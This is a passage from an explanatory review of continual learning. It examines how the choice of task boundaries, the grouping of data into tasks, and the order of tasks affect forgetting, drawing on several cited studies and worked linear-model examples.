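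Korte and colleagues also reviewed fourteen benchmarks and found that the documentation usually explains how to construct the tasks, for example by giving each one different classes, but seldom states how similar they are. Researchers have run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task, and commonly draw the classes at random for each run. A method may therefore face closely related tasks in one study and unrelated ones in another, even when both use the same benchmark. Only Continual World gives a number for each pair of tasks, which is the transfer that one particular agent achieved.

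### The same traffic, three sets of boundaries

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested the effect of task boundaries. Using 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider, they trained a transformer to predict a property of the traffic ten minutes ahead. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, keeping the stream, model and training budget the same. They also measured the optimal transport distance between the tasks' data.

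| | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring tasks | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Forgetting, ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Forgetting, replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Forgetting, elastic weight consolidation | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Forgetting, Learning without Forgetting | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

Forgetting here is a rise in squared error, multiplied by 1,000. The Learning without Forgetting method trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs on the new inputs.

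The method that forgot most depended on the task boundaries. It was replay with 9-day tasks and ordinary training with 44-day tasks. The distance between neighbouring tasks did not predict the forgetting. It was smallest for the 44-day tasks, where ordinary training forgot about fifty times as much as with 30-day tasks.

Cutting the data into tasks of different lengths also changed the correct answers, because Filat and colleagues divided each target by the largest value in that task's training data. For example, a value of 10 would become 0.1 in a 44-day task that peaks at 100, but 0.5 in a 9-day task that includes the same moment and peaks at 20. Some of the extra forgetting may therefore come from this rescaling. The results also include only three task lengths, and the standard deviations in the paper's comparison of methods describe differences between the cuts, not between repeated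 runs.

Filat and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the distances between tasks change. The distances changed most under the 9-day cut and least under the 44-day cut. The check can detect when a benchmark's task relations depend on arbitrary dates, but it doesn't predict forgetting, which was greatest under the 44-day cut.

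### Grouping facts by relation or at random

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The facts have no natural order, so dividing them into tasks also determines when the network sees each one. Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, divided 272,115 triples into four tasks in two ways. One kept all triples with the same relation together, and the other assigned triples at random. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on a score for how highly it ranks the correct answer.

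| Division into tasks | Forgetting, ordinary training | Forgetting, elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| By relation | 12.62 | 6.85 |
| Random | 2.81 | 5.08 |

With ordinary training, forgetting was 9.8 points higher when the tasks had different relations than when the tasks were random. Jhajj and Lin attribute this to the larger shift between tasks. The model's design suggests a more specific mechanism. Each entity and relation is represented as a vector, and training adjusts the vectors so that Paris plus "capital of" comes close to France. When a relation appears in only one task, its vector gets no further training on true facts after that task, but the vectors for Paris and France keep changing. With random tasks, nearly every relation keeps reappearing, so its vector can adjust along with the entity vectors.

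The effect of elastic weight consolidation also depended on how the tasks were divided. It almost doubled forgetting with the random division and nearly halved it with the other. Jhajj and Lin note that the gap between the divisions shrank to 1.8 points under this method, and take this as a sign that effective methods can work across different task constructions. But the gap shrank partly because the method increased forgetting with the random division.

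### Longer paths between tasks

Even when task boundaries are fixed, the order of the tasks can change how much a network forgets. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) trained networks to classify striped patterns in sets of three tasks. Swapping the second and third tasks changed average forgetting by 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

They then treated each ordering as a path and added up the distances between neighbouring tasks. The longest path caused less forgetting than the shortest, although they had expected the shortest, which puts similar tasks next to each other, to cause the least. When they calculated distance from the tasks' true parameters, the longest path reduced forgetting by 0.056 compared with the shortest.

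For real images the true parameters are unknown, so they used a measure based on the network:

c(j, k) = gₖᵀ Hⱼ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss on task k for a network trained on task j, and Hⱼ describes how sharply the loss on j curves around that network's weights. If those weights are at a minimum of the loss on j, a small step of size η towards k raises that loss by about ½η² · c(j, k). The measure therefore estimates immediate forgetting, and Bell and Lawrence expected low values to be best. But again the longest path, which had the largest total estimated forgetting across its task switches, left the least forgetting at the end on all four data sets, 0.035 to 0.105 less than the shortest path.

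The practical gain was modest. The longest path was significantly better than a random order on only one of the four data sets, the one made of pairs of handwritten digits. The difference between the longest and shortest paths was also smaller with ten tasks than with five, although those comparisons used different images.

### Deriving an order from pairwise similarities

Li and Hiratani explain why dissimilar neighbours can help, using Hiratani's linear model with many tasks. The calculation is simple when all the tasks have the same readout. Call the part of the correct answer that the student still lacks its gap on a task. Every gap starts at 1, and the squared gap is the error. Learning a task closes its gap and changes the outputs on every other task in proportion to the feature correlation ρ, so when the student learns task k,

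new gap on j = old gap on j − ρⱼₖ × old gap on k

A negative gap means the student overshoots the correct answer. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between tasks A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. The table shows two task orders.

| Order | Just learned | Gap on A | Gap on B | Gap on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| | B | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | C | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0 |
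| A, C, B | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| | C | −0.1875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| | B | −0.25 | 0 | −0.0625 |

The total error is 0.375² + 0.25² = 0.203 for the order A, B, C, but only 0.066 for A, C, B. In the second order, the student has already learned most of B from A and C, which leaves a gap of 0.125. Learning B last therefore requires only a small correction, which adds little error on the other two tasks.

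For any number of tasks and any readout correlations, Li and Hiratani derive the total error as

total error = ‖ C_out^½ (I + U)⁻¹ Uᵀ ‖²

C_out contains the readout correlations. U contains the feature correlations above the diagonal of a table that lists the tasks in learning order. Reordering the tasks rearranges U, so the error can change even though the similarity of each pair stays the same.

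To find general rules, they assumed that all pairs have roughly the same correlation and calculated the effect of a small increase for one pair. With seven tasks and an average correlation of 0.3, making the first two tasks more similar raises the total error, while making the first and last more similar lowers it. The analysis leads to two rules:

- Learn the least typical tasks first and the most typical last, where a task is typical if it is similar to many others.
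- Put dissimilar tasks next to each other, which is the longest path of Bell and Lawrence.

In the three-task example, only the first rule makes much difference. The orders A, C, B and B, C, A put the same tasks next to each other, so they have the same path length, but the total error is 0.066 for the first and 0.200 for the second. Task B is the most typical, so it should come last. With five tasks in a similar chain, the best order had about one-seventh the error of the worst.

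### Tests on images

For real images, Li and Hiratani estimate similarity by training one network on each task and testing it on the others without further training. They divide each loss by the loss with shuffled labels, take the square root, average the two directions, and subtract the result from 1. If the loss ratios are 0.25 from A to B and 0.49 from B to A, the similarity is 1 − (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4. With five tasks, this requires training five networks instead of trying all 120 orders.

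Two rules for ordering tasks raised final accuracy in networks with one shared output layer. The tests used 100 sets of five two-class tasks from each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Putting typical tasks last gave higher accuracy than putting them first or using a random order on all three data sets. Putting dissimilar tasks next to each other also gave higher accuracy than a random order or the shortest path, which keeps similar tasks together. Putting typical tasks last was slightly better on average.

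This suggests that the rules work beyond the linear model. However, the similarity estimate assumes matching readouts, which random pairs of classes on shared outputs may not have. The method also needs examples from every task before training begins. With those examples, training on all the tasks together would avoid the problem, unless joint training is impractical.

### Where the ordering rules disagree

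Other linear theories support parts of this advice. Lin and colleagues find that if the tasks' true weights have equal lengths, learning the tasks furthest from the rest first minimises the final error. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study tasks that one set of weights can solve together. Learning a task moves the current weights to the nearest point that solves it, so by Pythagoras's theorem

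(distance to the shared solution after)² = (distance before)² − (length of the move)²

A greedy learner therefore picks the task that requires the largest move or, in a simpler version, the task on which it currently has the largest error. Both versions beat random orders on artificial regression tasks and on CIFAR-100 classes with a pretrained network's features. Estimating the errors from 1% of the data worked just as well.

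But choosing the best next task at each step doesn't always produce the best sequence. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of tasks on which a single pass in this greedy order leaves a substantial average loss however many tasks there are, while the loss under random ordering is guaranteed to shrink towards zero. If the greedy learner can repeat tasks, its loss is also guaranteed to shrink towards zero, though the guaranteed rate is slower. Similarly, one of the best orders in Li and Hiratani's simulations did worse than average until about the fourth task.

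The bounds of Cao and colleagues conflict on how to order similar tasks. For strongly convex losses, they favour spacing similar tasks apart when each task has enough data, and placing them close together otherwise. For general convex losses, they favour placing them close together. The switch depends on a factor of 4 that comes from the inequalities in the proof, so it may reflect a loose bound rather than a real change in the best order.

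For language models, *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) plans fine-tuning sequences around how harmful each transition is, and recommends avoiding abrupt transitions between highly incompatible tasks. This need not contradict the advice to separate similar tasks. The theory of Tsipory and colleagues assumes that one solution fits all the tasks, and Li and Hiratani's two rules come mainly from the case of identical readouts. In these settings, "dissimilar" means that tasks share few features, not that they need opposed answers.

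The effect of task order also depends on the learner. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, reports a 21-point difference between two orders of the same tasks for a model with a single low-rank adapter. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning remained stable when the task order changed.

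### What a symmetric measure leaves out

A similarity measure that ignores direction can still help to order three or more tasks, as the three-task example shows, because each task's position determines which gaps remain when the student reaches it. With only two tasks and matching readouts, Li and Hiratani's formula gives the same total error, ρ²(1 − ρ)², in either order.

For other pairs, the amount of forgetting can depend strongly on which task is learned first. In the earlier example of two inputs with equal labels and a cosine of 0.5, where b is twice as long as a, learning a and then b caused no forgetting, but learning b and then a does. A linear model that learns b first outputs only 0.25 on a, and correcting that error raises its output on b from 1 to 1.75, a squared error of 0.56.

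The missing information is the error on the second task after training on the first, which is 0 from a to b and 0.75 from b to a. Li and Hiratani's procedure already measures transfer in both directions, so keeping the two scores separate would require no extra measurements. A good prediction also requires a measure of how strongly the first task relies on the shared features, which Doan and colleagues include in their formula. Bell and Lawrence's curvature measure combines both kinds of information and differs by direction.

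A directional score for every pair of tasks still isn't enough for a long sequence, because a network that has learned A and then B may have a different error on C than one that has learned only B. The greedy method of Tsipory and colleagues therefore measures the current model's errors again before choosing each task.

### A measure tied to one learner

One could reply to Korte and colleagues that similarity should depend on the learner because forgetting does. The traffic experiment supports this, since the same 44-day tasks caused heavy forgetting under ordinary training and none under elastic weight consolidation. For someone about to train a particular network, the most useful measure uses that network in its current state and accounts for the training method.

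Such a measure depends on the network as well as the benchmark, so two laboratories with different networks would report different similarities for the same tasks. Even the measures of Shan and colleagues, which need only a random network, change with that network's depth. Methods also become harder to compare. If one method teaches a network to separate two tasks, the tasks become less similar when measured by that network's features, so the same similarity score may correspond to different pairs of tasks under different methods.

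Measuring similarity on a shared reference network avoids some of these problems. Continual World's table of transfer scores works this way, since everyone can cite the same numbers even if their own agents behave differently. Korte and colleagues point out that language model studies that start from the same released model at least share the same earlier training, whatever it was. Similarities measured on that model are therefore comparable between studies. They still depend on the model as well as the tasks, so anyone using them to predict forgetting in a different network would have to test whether they apply there.
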